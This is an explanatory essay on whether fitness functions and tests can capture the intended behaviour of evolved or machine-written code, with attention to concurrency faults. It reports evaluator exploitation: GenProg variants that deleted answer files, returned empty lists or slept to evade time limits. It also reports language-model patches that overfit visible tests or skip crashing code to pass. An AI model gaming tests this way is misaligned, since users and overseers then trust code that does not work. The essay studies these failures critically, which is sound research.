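# Can a human-written fitness function capture the full intended behaviour of evolved code that runs alongside other code?

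## What is evolved code, and what does a fitness function tell the search?

Evolved code is program text that a computer produces by trial and selection. The computer makes many altered copies of a program, called variants, runs and scores each one, and bases the next round on those that scored well. People write the fitness function, the rule that turns a variant's behaviour into a score. Programmers use this method to speed up existing software, repair bugs, and look for new algorithms.

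People were already asking in the early 1990s whether a scoring rule can capture everything its writers want. In *Out of Control*, Kevin Kelly describes a lecture by the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. A student could see how to make a system evolve what one wants, but asked how to be sure it would not also evolve what one does not want. "You can't," Kauffman replied. Kelly argues that people can often define a wanted result narrowly enough to breed for it, but they do not know all the unwanted results, and the list of those they do know is too long to be practical.

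David Ackley, a computer scientist whom Kelly also interviewed, went further. He called "correct" a property of small systems and expected people to judge large, changing ones by their "survivability", or how well they respond to the unexpected. Danny Hillis, who hoped to evolve flight software under attack from hostile test programs, was more optimistic, and wanted machines to solve problems that people "merely know how to state". These were opinions, and nobody had yet evolved software on the scale the three men had in mind. But stating the problem is the difficult part, and a fitness function is a way of doing that.

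### The evolutionary loop

Suppose a routine should sort a list of whole numbers from smallest to largest. Its score is how many of ten lists it returns in order.

The search needs a starting program. Suppose this one walks once along the list and swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order. A single walk is enough only for lists that are already nearly sorted, say three of the ten, so the program scores 3. The computer then creates variants by copying the program a few hundred times and changing each copy at random. It deletes the swap in one, reverses the comparison in another, and repeats the walk in a third. The evaluator, the software that runs and scores the variants, gives each one the ten lists, stops any that run too long, and checks the lists they return. The variant without a swap returns every list unchanged and scores 1, because one list was already in order. The variant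 that walks twice scores 5.

The computer then selects the high scorers as parents of the next round, drops most of the others, and repeats the cycle until some variant scores 10 or it reaches a set limit. A variant that makes one pass through the list for each item in it will score 10. The search can find this variant without a theory of sorting, using only the score and whatever the starting program and the permitted changes already contain.

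Counting correctly sorted lists is a coarse measure, since a variant that almost sorts every list may score no better than one that does nothing. O'Neill, Nicolau and Agapitos (2014), in *Experiments in Program Synthesis with Grammatical Evolution*, used a finer measure when they evolved Python code for the same task. They took five lists of between 8 and 20 numbers and computed, for each list, the share of neighbouring pairs in the output in which the second number was larger. A grammar, or set of rules, limited which statements a variant could contain. When the grammar allowed only loops, comparisons and assignments, no run found a sorting program, even after the researchers raised the population from 500 variants to 10,000. When they added a ready-made instruction that swaps two items, all 100 runs with nested loops succeeded. One of the successful programs, from generation 10, consists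 of two loops around a single comparison and swap. The scoring rule had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from the instruction the researchers added.

### Four practices

The sorting experiment belongs to genetic programming, which builds programs from scratch. *Evolutionary Improvement of Programs* (White, Arcuri and Clark, 2011) traces the idea to at least 1985 and credits John Koza with making it popular in 1992. Koza and Poli explain in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* that the user supplies the programs' building blocks, a fitness measure, some settings and a stopping rule, and the computer assembles the first programs at random.

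Koza and Poli's worked example is a search for a formula equal to x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1. Fitness is the area between a program's curve and the target curve, so lower is better. The run starts with four random programs: x + 1, with an error of 0.67; x² + 1, with 1.0; the constant 2, with 1.67; and x, with 2.67. The computer copies the best one unchanged. It mutates the constant 2 into the constant 1, which reduces the error to 1.0. Then it crosses the two best programs by swapping a piece of each, and one of the offspring is exactly x² + x + 1. Real runs need thousands or millions of programs and many generations. Selection is probabilistic, so a poor program sometimes becomes a parent and the best one sometimes does not. Koza and Poli say the purpose of the fitness measure is "to specify what the human wants". It can do so completely in this example because the human already has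 the formula.

Genetic improvement starts from software that already works. Petke, Haraldsson and colleagues (2018), in *Genetic Improvement of Software*, define it as automated search for better versions of existing programs, and Brownlee, Haraldsson and Woodward (2020), in *Genetic improvement*, quote a description by the researcher Wolfgang Banzhaf: genetic programming that begins with "a nearly complete program". White and colleagues took eight short functions in the programming language C and searched for faster versions with the same behaviour. They scored each variant, again with lower as better, by

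f = 128 · n(E) + n(I), where n(x) = x / (x + 1).

E is the total difference between the variant's outputs and the correct ones on one set of tests, and I is the number of machine instructions that the variant executes on another set. The function n maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. The instruction count can never add more than 1 to the score, while an error of a single unit adds 64, so a variant with any error on the tests always ranks below a variant with none. Variants without errors are ranked only by instruction count. On a bubble sort, which works by repeated walks like those in the example above, the best variant executed 38.3 per cent fewer instructions than the original. It reused an input variable as a counter and shortened each walk by one item, which is safe because the largest numbers have by then settled at the end. The researchers checked their final programs on 1,000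 tests that the search had not used, and still advised people to verify the output by hand.

Evolutionary bug repair also starts from existing software. *Representations and Operators for Improving Evolutionary Software Repair* (Le Goues, Weimer and Forrest, 2012) studies GenProg, which takes a C program, at least one test that the program fails because of a known bug, and tests that it passes and should keep passing. GenProg changes the program by deleting a statement, inserting a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or replacing a statement with such a copy. A variant that cannot be compiled into runnable form scores zero. Any other variant's score is a weighted sum of the tests it passes, in which the tests for the bug count twice as much as all the others together. The search stops at the first variant that passes every test. By that standard, GenProg repaired 60 of 105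 real bugs in eight programs totalling 5.1 million lines.

In the newest systems, the variants are written by a language model, an AI system that can read and write text and code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's version in *AlphaEvolve*, and Google has used some of the resulting code in its own computing systems. The user marks which blocks of code may change and writes an evaluator, a function that returns one or more numbers for each candidate. In each round, the system draws a parent program and some other past programs from a database and puts them in a prompt that asks the model for an edit. It then applies the edit to the parent, runs the evaluator on the result, and stores the new program with its scores. In its *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, Google Cloud asks users to start with code that is already functionally correct, which makes the commercial product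 similar to genetic improvement.

The search system can be much smaller. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) uses one script, makes one model call per round and keeps only the best program so far instead of a population. It still broke ten circle-packing records at a cost of $28.

When a language model writes the variants, its prompt can include instructions, equations and whole research papers. Some of what the user wants can therefore influence the variants without being part of the score, which isn't possible with random mutation. Selection still depends on the score, however, so a variant that follows the instructions but scores badly will usually lose to one that scores well without following them. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that some desirable qualities, such as a program's simplicity, are hard to capture precisely in the user's function. They have a language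 model grade those qualities, and either add its grade to the scores or discard programs that fall short.

### From intention to score

The intended behaviour of a piece of code is everything the person who commissions it wants from it, whether or not they write it down. Someone who commissions a sorting routine wants the output to be in order and to contain every item of the input and nothing else. The routine should also finish in reasonable time, leave the rest of the computer's memory alone, and perhaps leave the original list unchanged in case another part of the program still needs it. Few people would write down all of these requirements.

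Sometimes the intention is not settled when the search begins. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Most participants began with a light description and refined it as results came in. The researchers coined the word "intentmaking" for finding out what one wants by trying to specify it. One participant was looking for a way to slice every edge of a geometric object with as few flat cuts as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions gave the search too little to work with, so the participant and a member of the team discussed partial credit for slicing most of the edges. The mathematician warned that the 99 per cent case is very different from the 100 per cent case, and they settled on the idea of a heavy penalty for missed edges. A fitness function may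 therefore depart from the intention on purpose, because a score that matches the intention exactly can fail to guide the search.

A specification is an explicit statement of required behaviour, in prose, in logic or as a set of tests. "The output is in ascending order" is one specification for sorting, but a routine that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Adding "and contains exactly the items of the input" rules that routine out but sets no limit on time or memory. In genetic improvement, the original program usually serves as the specification, including its faults. One of the functions that White and colleagues used computes factorials with 32-bit numbers. The factorial of 34 has 39 digits, too many for 32 bits, and the original returns 0 for 34 and everything above it. Some of the fastest variants skipped the multiplication for such inputs and returned 0 immediately. They matched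 the original perfectly, even though 0 is the wrong answer. The researchers point out that no search could have recovered the intended behaviour from the code alone.

The fitness function can be narrower than the specification. The rule that O'Neill and colleagues printed with their paper rewards neighbouring numbers that rise, but does not check that the output holds the same numbers as the input. Each of their five lists contains every whole number from 0 up to its largest exactly once, so a program that ignored its input and wrote 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on would earn full marks. Their variants could not do this because the grammar let them fill the output only with numbers from the input, so part of the specification was in the grammar. The rule is also too strict, because it counts a pair only if the second number is larger, and the correctly sorted list 1, 2, 2 would get half marks. None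 of the five lists has a repeated number, and neither gap affected the experiment.

A fitness function is a rule, and an evaluator is the software that applies it on a particular machine, with its own time limits and possibly its own bugs. If the evaluator stops every variant after one second, a slow but correct sorting routine scores nothing, even though the rule about rising neighbours sets no time limit. Many writers still use the two terms for the same thing, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which reports on work with AlphaEvolve, does so explicitly.

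In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) use language-model search to design algorithms for computer systems. They state explicitly that their approach depends on a reliable verifier, one that can accurately determine whether a candidate solves the problem. They argue that performance problems meet this condition because one can run a candidate on preset workloads and measure the result. The argument is convincing for speed on those workloads, but the measurements cannot show whether the workloads represent everything the system will encounter.

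The evaluator also fixes the test envelope, which is the inputs, hardware, load and surrounding software under which a variant is scored. White and colleagues measured their final sorting programs on a simulated processor with no operating system loaded and nothing else running, and they used lists of 1 to 16 numbers for the speed tests.

### Code that runs beside other code

Most software in daily use shares its machine with other programs. A thread is a series of instructions that a computer carries out one after another, and a program can have many threads in progress at once. A processor with several cores runs some of them at the same time, while a single core switches rapidly between them. Threads of the same program normally share memory, which means they read and write the same stored values. For example, one thread may be sorting a list while another adds up its items.

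Programmers use synchronisation to stop threads from interfering with each other. Synchronisation instructions make one thread wait for another. A lock is a token that only one thread can hold at a time. If the sorting thread holds the lock on the list, the adding thread waits until the sorting thread finishes and releases it. This works only if every thread takes the lock before it touches the list. A barrier is a point in the program where each thread waits until all of them have reached it. Four threads could each sort a quarter of a long list, wait at a barrier, and then start merging the quarters.

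An interleaving is one order in which the steps of several threads can run. If threads A and B each have two steps, and each thread runs its own steps in sequence, six interleavings are possible: AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BAAB, BABA and BBAA. The operating system and the hardware determine which one occurs, and this can differ between runs. A sorting routine that runs alone in a single thread has only one interleaving. An evaluator that runs a multi-threaded variant once on each of ten lists observes at most ten.

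## What can code do that its fitness tests never checked?

Selection depends only on what the evaluator records. If two variants give the same answers on every test and take the same time, they get the same score and the search may keep either, even if one also deletes a file when run on 31 December.

Some unrecorded behaviour even improves the score. If the fitness function rewards speed, as it did in White and colleagues' experiments, any work that no test checks only adds running time. For example, a sorting routine might first check that its list contains numbers. If every test list does, a variant without this check returns the same answers sooner and scores higher. Removing a lock has the same effect if no other code runs during the test. Because the score doesn't distinguish precautions from wasted work, selection tends to remove both.

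Faulty code can also pass the tests when the fitness function does not reward speed. Deleting a faulty feature often takes one edit, while repairing it may take several. A search that stops at the first variant to pass every test, as GenProg does, may well find the deletion first.

### Counting what the tests leave open

A function that reads one byte, a number from 0 to 255, and answers yes or no might decide whether a file name may contain a given character. Its complete behaviour is a table of 256 independent answers, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible tables, or about 10⁷⁷. Twenty tests on different bytes fix twenty answers and leave 236 open, so 2²³⁶ tables, about 10⁷¹, pass all twenty tests. If the person who commissioned the function has a definite answer in mind for every byte, only one of these tables is right.

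Each test halves the number of remaining tables, so twenty tests rule out all but about one in a million. If the input is a single byte, 256 tests cover every case. Exhaustive testing is impractical for larger inputs. A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and an evaluator running a billion tests per second would need nearly 600 years to try them all.

If the function's answer also depends on one extra bit, which is on only when another program is active, the table grows to 512 entries. Testing all 256 bytes with the bit off checks only half of them. The untested half still allows 2²⁵⁶ possible behaviours, as many as the original function had before any testing. A real neighbouring program has far more than two states, and the possible interleavings multiply the cases again.

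The extra bit matters only if it can influence the function, for example through shared memory, a file or the clock. The people who set up the search can prevent this by permitting only variants that use nothing except their input. This restriction closes the gap without any help from the tests. O'Neill and colleagues' grammar restricted their sorting programs in a similar way.

### Starting from working code

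The byte count treats every table as equally likely, which isn't true in real searches. Genetic improvement and bug repair start from a program that already does nearly everything right. Language models add a bias towards the sort of code people write. Most of the variants such a search tries therefore behave sensibly, and nearly all of the 2²³⁶ tables never occur.

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made one random change at a time to 22 programs, 14 of them off-the-shelf software. They deleted a statement or instruction, copied one to another place, or swapped two, and they changed only code that the tests run. On average, 36.8 per cent of the altered programs still passed every test.

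Poor tests probably explain part of that figure. The average was 43.7 per cent for the larger programs, whose tests ran less than two-fifths of the code, and 26.7 per cent for four sorting programs whose ten tests ran every instruction. The researchers examined 35 surviving versions of a bubble sort by hand and found that all were valid sorting programs. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal values without affecting the result, and most of the rest did some redundant work. Finding 35 correct programs in a row would be almost impossible if a search drew evenly from all the behaviours that ten tests allow.

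However, variants that passed the same tests did not always behave the same way on other inputs. In a further experiment, Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs, withheld the tests that would expose them, and generated 5,000 variants of each program that passed the remaining tests. For eight of the programs, at least one variant also passed the withheld test, so in these cases the difference in behaviour was useful.

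Whether a variant is valid also depends on the code it runs alongside. Of the 35 bubble sorts, 14 changed the spacing of the output or the value the program returns when it finishes. The specification mentioned neither, so the researchers were right to count these variants as correct. But another program that reads the output by column position or checks the returned value could fail.

Schulte and colleagues kept any change that left the test results as they were. A bug repair has to change at least one result, so a pass is much weaker evidence. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, examined the patches that two repair systems, SPR and Prophet, could make to eight large programs with 69 known bugs. Both systems test a list of small edits near the suspected fault, rather than evolving code. For 45 of the bugs, no list contained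 a correct patch. For the other 24, there was usually just one, and never more than four. Wrong patches that passed all the tests typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by up to a thousand to one. For PHP, which had about ten times as many tests as any other program studied, the ratio was only tens to one.

Starting near working code therefore reduces the odds from astronomical to perhaps a thousand to one, and a large test suite reduces them further. Prophet overcame much of the remaining odds with information from outside the tests, ranking its edits by features learned from successful human patches. Its standard list contained a correct patch for 19 of the bugs, and for 15 of those the first patch to pass was correct. When Long and Rinard lengthened the lists to cover more bugs, the systems often repaired fewer bugs correctly, partly because a wrong patch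 passed first.

### Three loopholes in GenProg's tests

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts of evolution experiments that surprised the people who ran them. Three of the accounts concern GenProg, and two of its developers, Stephanie Forrest and Westley Weimer, co-authored the paper.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

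In another experiment, the fitness function compared each variant's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many variants suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still plainly broken. One variant had deleted the text files, which caused the evaluator to score it and all its peers as perfect.

The third project limited each variant's processor time so that none could run indefinitely. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so these programs never reached the limit.

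Only the variant that deleted the files changed anything outside itself. Other programs relied on those files, so the evaluator misjudged variants that had not touched them. The table in the byte example cannot record such an effect because it lists only a function's answers. The empty list was only a wrong answer. The sleeping program also changed nothing outside itself, although in a larger system it would delay any program waiting for its result.

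All three are cases of evaluator exploitation, which means gaining score through a gap in the evaluator without doing the intended task better. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for evolution than doing the task. They also report that researchers eventually fixed every case by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour. Their collection was selected from 90 submitted stories, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The failures were also easy to notice, since people are likely to inspect a broken program that has a perfect score.

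### Patches that passed and patches that worked

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) documents less conspicuous failures. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in a separate study from the one with 60 repairs. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the 414 patches behind the 55 reported repairs. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the tests that had guided the search, and correct if it removed the bug.

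Only 110 of the 414 patches were plausible. The other 304 had passed because of faults in the evaluator, and all of these were patches to two programs. One was the interpreter that runs code written in the programming language PHP. Its test script was also written in PHP and ran on the patched interpreter, so a patch could make the script crash, and the evaluator could count the crash as a pass. The other program was libtiff, an image library. For 73 of its 78 tests, the script checked only that the software had finished without reporting an error, and did not check the image.

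Five of the 110 plausible patches were correct, and those five repaired 2 of the 105 bugs. Qi and colleagues had a possible motive to mark harshly, because they were developing competing methods, but they supplied a test that exposes the fault in every patch they called incorrect. They also noted that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes of function, which makes the benchmark a somewhat odd target for any repair tool.

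All but 6 of the 110 plausible patches amounted to a single deletion, or to a single instruction to leave a function or the program early. Often the test that exposed the bug was the only one that used a particular feature. Removing the feature's code made that test pass, and because no other test checked the feature, the wrong patch passed them all.

Some of these deletions did harm. One bug in libtiff was a faulty check for numbers too large for the computer to store. The patches removed the check, which reopened an old security hole through which a remote attacker could run their own code. Other patches left programs unable to do routine work such as decompressing files. Some deleted the code that gives a variable its starting value, so the program used whatever was already in memory, which could be harmless on the test machine but wrong elsewhere. Others removed instructions that release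 memory after use, so the program would gradually use more and more memory. A short test on a machine running little else is unlikely to reveal either of these last two problems.

Qi and colleagues then built a repair tool called Kali that can only remove functionality. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, makes a function return early, or deletes a statement. On the same 105 bugs, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for 2. The comparison is a little unfair to GenProg, because its searches had often stopped at a patch that a faulty script accepted. Even so, a method that writes no new logic did at least as well on the tests as an evolutionary search.

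The researchers then tried better tests. They corrected the scripts, added a test for every wrong patch, and reran the searches that had gone wrong. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After the researchers added tests against these as well, GenProg found no patches. Its edits may have been unable to produce a correct patch for most of these bugs. The fitness function may also have given too little guidance, because most of the bugs came with a single failing test. The unrepaired program then passes every test but one, so a partial repair cannot raise its score.

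Another group soon found a similar pattern in Java programs. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs*, Durieux, Martinez and colleagues (2015) wrote their own version of GenProg and a reduced version of Kali. They ran these and Nopol, a tool that repairs conditions, on 224 bugs from a public collection that others had assembled. The tools produced 59 patches for 41 of the bugs. The researchers inspected 42 of the patches and judged 8 correct and 26 incorrect, but lacked the specialist knowledge to decide on the remaining 8.

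People on both sides of this debate have since looked back on it. In 2025, the conference that had published Qi and colleagues' paper invited them to give a most-influential-paper talk. According to the talk's summary, they had planned to present a new repair algorithm until reviewers steered them towards correctness. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote that many of GenProg's original design decisions mattered less than its demonstration that a computer could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs.

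### Tests that the search never used

Qi and colleagues had to judge patches one by one. In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the problem across many patches at once in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*. They used held-out tests, which serve only to judge the result of the search.

The researchers collected 998 faulty versions of six short C programs, submitted by students in a first programming course. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote the first set from the assignment. A tool generated most of the second from a correct solution, so that the tests exercised every branch of that solution. GenProg searched for patches using all or some of the instructor's tests, and the researchers then ran each successful patch on the second set.

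By definition, every successful patch passed all the tests used in its search. The median GenProg patch passed 75.0 per cent of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7 per cent, so the patches had overfitted to the search tests. Patches were better when the search used more of the instructor's tests. If a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was at least as likely to break something else as to fix the program. Smith and colleagues also took a vote among several patches for the same program on each answer, but this barely helped because the patches were too similar.

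In one of the exercises, students had to write a function that returns the median, or middle value, of three numbers. Three different numbers can come in six orders, and one student's program failed only when the first number was the largest and the third was the median. For this program, the researchers reversed the roles of the two test sets and gave GenProg the six generated tests.

One of the resulting patches passed all six tests. It made the program return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. Only one test met that condition, with the numbers 2, 0 and 1, and there the third number is the median. For 6, 2 and 8, however, the patched program returns 8 instead of 6. The patch fixed one order of the numbers but broke two others. From a different random start, GenProg found a patch that returns the median in all six orders. Both patches had the same score because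 both passed every test in the search.

Students overfitted too. They could submit a program as often as they liked, but learned only how many of the instructor's tests it had passed. Their final versions also failed held-out tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students and the repair tools, although the students' results varied more. Overfitting is therefore not unique to evolution. But these students were beginners working on programs of about 20 lines. For the large programs that Qi and colleagues examined, the human patches were typically correct and usually changed or added logic, whereas GenProg's removed it.

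### Repair with language models

Ten years later, in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, Ahmed and Shinnar (2025) asked the same question about language models. A model writes each patch from a description of the problem rather than evolving it, but it also uses tests to choose and improve its patches, so the same kind of overfitting can occur.

The study used 449 real problem reports from Python projects and two models that have since been superseded, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For each report, a model wrote a patch and a visible test, and the researchers checked the patch against hidden tests from the project. Of the patches that passed the model's own test, 50 of Claude's 229 (21.8 per cent) and 58 of GPT-4o's 176 (33.0 per cent) failed the hidden ones. The researchers then let the models revise patches that had not yet passed, for up to 15 rounds. More patches passed the visible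 tests, but the share of these that failed the hidden ones rose to 25.5 per cent for Claude and 35.9 per cent for GPT-4o. In one case the model chained three text replacements together just to satisfy the visible test.

Ahmed and Shinnar call their findings "less drastic" than those of 2015, because using the visible tests improved results on the hidden ones on average. Part of the remaining gap came from poor tests. When the researchers showed the models the project's own test for each problem, only 5.8 per cent of the passing Claude patches and 11.3 per cent of the passing GPT-4o patches broke something that had worked before. These figures are shares of patches that fail, so they are not directly comparable with those of Smith and colleagues, who measured the share of tests that a typical patch passes.

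Deletion patches still occur too. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes how a language model can pass a security test by skipping the code that crashes, disabling the feature, or treating the test input as a special case.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, did something close to the byte count on real code. They studied 52 tasks in which a new version of Python, Node.js or the database SQLite breaks or alters an existing program. For each task they drew up a finite list of possible repairs, so they could run every one and count how many wrong repairs a set of tests would accept. Tests on typical inputs accepted 41.0 per cent of the wrong repairs. Adding one test on an unusual input, which the researchers took from the release notes, cut this to 6.5 per cent.

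In the byte example, every test removes exactly half of the remaining behaviours, but here a single test removed about 84 per cent of the surviving wrong repairs. Real mistakes tend to cluster, and someone who knows what has changed can aim a test at the cluster.

The result depends on which wrong repairs are included. Chen and colleagues later added some designed to match the old program on typical inputs, and 16.8 per cent of these passed even with the extra test. They also had models write whole programs. For wrong programs that ran without an error, the extra test reduced acceptance from 51.7 to 11.4 per cent when gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, wrote them. GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest model in the study, made few mistakes, but they were harder to catch, and the extra test reduced acceptance of such programs only from 71.3 to 48.1 per cent.

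More demanding tests can also reject good code. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) ran tests written by language models against 82,579 patches. The setup best at rejecting wrong patches caught 88.57 per cent of them, but it accepted only 50.20 per cent of the correct ones. A test may check for a detail that one particular solution has but nobody required. An evolutionary search with such a test in its fitness function would discard variants that do everything their users want.

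Even careful inspection does not always settle whether a patch is right. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on only 118 of them.

An audit examined 877 patches from three language-model systems, all of which had passed the tests of a standard benchmark. The auditors ran the rest of the projects' own tests, and 68 of the patches failed. They then generated new inputs and found 260 patches that behaved differently from the developers' solutions. They inspected 77 of these by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide on the other 51. A patch can differ from the developers' solution on an input for which nobody has specified what the program should do.

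## Why can code that works alone fail when other code runs at the same time?

GenProg's wrong patches failed on some input even when the patched program ran alone. A routine can also give the right answer for every input when it runs alone, but fail when another thread uses the same data or locks.

### A lost update and a deadlock

Suppose a website keeps its number of visitors in a shared variable named count. Two threads handle visitors, and each runs this routine, with its own private variable t:

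```
read count into t
add 1 to t
write t back to count
```

If count starts at 0 and the threads run one after the other, count ends at 2. But suppose thread 1 reads the 0, and thread 2 then runs all three of its steps and sets count to 1. Thread 1 still has the old 0 in t, so it adds one and also writes 1, leaving count at 1 after two visitors. Programmers call this a lost update. It is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on how the threads' steps interleave. A lock prevents it if each thread holds the lock from its read until its write is done.

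Locks can cause trouble of their own when there are several. Suppose a bank's program has lock A for the account balances and lock B for the log of payments, and two of its routines need both:

```
make a payment:             check the log:
  take lock A                 take lock B
  take lock B                 take lock A
  change the balances         compare log and balances
  add a line to the log       release lock A
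  release lock B              release lock B
  release lock A
```

Two routines may each need locks A and B, and each may finish every time it runs alone. If one thread takes A to make a payment while another takes B to check the log, the first then waits for B and the second waits for A. Neither will release the lock it holds, so both wait forever, which is called a deadlock. Programmers usually prevent this by having all code in the program take A before B. A test that runs one routine at a time cannot reveal whether the routine follows this rule, so a variant that takes the locks in the opposite order gets the same score as before.

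The lost update breaks a safety requirement, which is that something bad, such as a wrong count, never happens. The deadlock breaks a liveness requirement, which is that something good, such as a payment finishing, eventually happens.

Fixing one of these faults can cause the other. If the checking routine stops taking lock A, the deadlock disappears, but the routine may now read the balances halfway through a payment. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) examined 105 concurrency bugs, meaning faults that appear only in some interleavings, from the database MySQL, the web server Apache, the Mozilla browser suite and the office suite OpenOffice. Developers had fixed 61 per cent of the 31 deadlocks this way, by stopping one thread from acquiring a lock or other resource, and the researchers warn that such a fix can introduce a new fault. A repair tool would count the same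 edit as a success if its only failing test was the one that hangs.

### Counting the interleavings

Suppose n threads each have m steps, which makes nm steps in all. If the steps could occur in any order, there would be (nm)! orders. But each thread runs its own steps in sequence, so only one of the m! ways of arranging a thread's steps among the positions they occupy is possible. This is true of each of the n threads, so the number of interleavings is

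(nm)! / (m!)ⁿ.

For two threads of two steps each, the formula gives 24 / 4 = 6 interleavings. For two threads of ten steps each, it gives 184,756, and adding a third thread of ten steps raises this to 5,550,996,791,340. An evaluator that tried a million interleavings per second would need 64 days to cover those thirty steps on a single input.

The two visitor threads have three steps each, so their steps can interleave in 20 ways. Only the two in which one thread finishes before the other starts give the right count. The other 18 lose an update.

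Eighteen of the 20 interleavings produce the fault, but it can still be hard to find because the interleavings are not equally likely. The three steps take a few billionths of a second, while a processor core usually runs a thread for far longer than that before switching to another. On a lightly loaded test machine, nearly every run may follow one of the two correct interleavings. Lu and colleagues note that heavy load makes concurrency bugs more likely to appear, even with only two threads, because the threads compete for resources and the processor switches between them more often.

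### How selection treats a rare fault

Suppose a variant that has lost a lock runs slightly faster than its parent but fails in one run in 10,000. If the evaluator runs each variant 100 times, the chance that all 100 runs of this variant succeed is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. When they all succeed, the faulty variant gets full marks for correctness and a better mark for speed than its parent.

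If the code fails on average once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure (0.9999ʳ = 0.05, where r is the number of runs). If people then use the code a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

| Share of runs that fail | Chance of passing 100 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Failures in a million uses |
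|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.003% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 30,000 | 100 |

A human programmer can also forget a lock, and 100 tests would miss that mistake just as often. But programmers do not usually delete each lock in turn to see whether the tests still pass. An evolutionary search that rewards speed does something close to this. Each time it removes a lock without a visible failure, the program gets faster, and the search can then try removing another lock from the faster version. Evolution has removed barriers from programs for graphics processors in the same way.

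The tests almost always eliminate a variant that fails in one run in ten, but almost never eliminate one that fails in one run in 10,000. Faults that survive the search are therefore likely to be those that rarely cause a failure, and these are the hardest for developers to reproduce after a user reports them.

More runs help, but they take time. Running each of 1,000 variants 30,000 times means 30 million runs, which would take one machine about three and a half days at a hundredth of a second per run. An evaluator could reserve the long test for the few best variants.

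This arithmetic assumes that every run has the same independent chance of failing, but real test runs can be much more alike than that. In *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (2010), Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues measured how much interleavings vary in a stress test, which runs a program many times under heavy load. They tested a queue from which several threads take work. Of the 168 possible pairs of events they listed, the stress test produced at most 20 per cent, and runs after the first 8,192 added no new pairs. If a fault needs one of the missing pairs, 30,000 runs may be no more likely to reveal it than 8,000.

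### What a specification must include about other code

The visitor routine meets the specification "The routine raises count by one" when it runs alone, but can violate it when a second copy runs at the same time. In *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, Owicki and Gries (1976) describe precisely what this specification is missing.

They begin with an ordinary proof that the routine works alone. The proof places an assertion, a statement that must be true at that moment, before and after each step. If c is the value of count at the start, the assertions for the visitor routine are:

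```
{ count = c }
read count into t
{ t = c  and  count = c }
add 1 to t
{ t = c + 1  and  count = c }
write t back to count
{ count = c + 1 }
```

Now suppose another thread is about to take a step T. Owicki and Gries require that T leave every one of these assertions true. If P is an assertion in the first routine's proof, and pre(T) is the assertion that comes before T in the other routine's own proof, the condition is

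{ P and pre(T) } T { P }.

In words, if P and pre(T) are both true when the other thread takes step T, P is still true afterwards. If this holds for every assertion in each routine and every such step in the other, the proofs are free of interference, and each remains valid while the other routine runs.

The visitor routine fails this test. The proof depends on the assertion count = c between thread 1's read and its write, but thread 2's write makes it false by changing count to c + 1. The failed check shows which step causes the error and which code a lock has to cover. With the lock in place, no other thread can change count while that code runs, so the assertions inside it don't need to be checked.

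Owicki and Gries analyse a similar example. x starts at 0, and one thread adds 1 to it while another adds 2, each in a single indivisible step. Before the first thread's step, x is 0 or 2, and afterwards it is 1 or 3. Before the second thread's step, x is 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 2 or 3. Four short checks show that neither thread's step makes the other thread's assertions about x false. When both have finished, x must be 1 or 3 and also 2 or 3, so it is 3. They note that if the first addition is no longer indivisible, x can end up less than 3.

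Two visitor threads that both add 1 are slightly harder, because the value of x no longer shows which has run. With assertions about x alone, one could prove only that the final value is at least 1. Owicki and Gries handle such cases by adding variables, used only in the proof, that record what each thread has done.

Their method needs a finished proof of every routine that shares the data. An evolutionary search keeps changing the routine, so each new variant needs a new proof and new checks against all the other routines. Seven years later, Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, objected that a check at the end might expose a wrong assumption after people had already built a great deal of work on it. He proposed writing the assumption into the specification before anyone writes the code.

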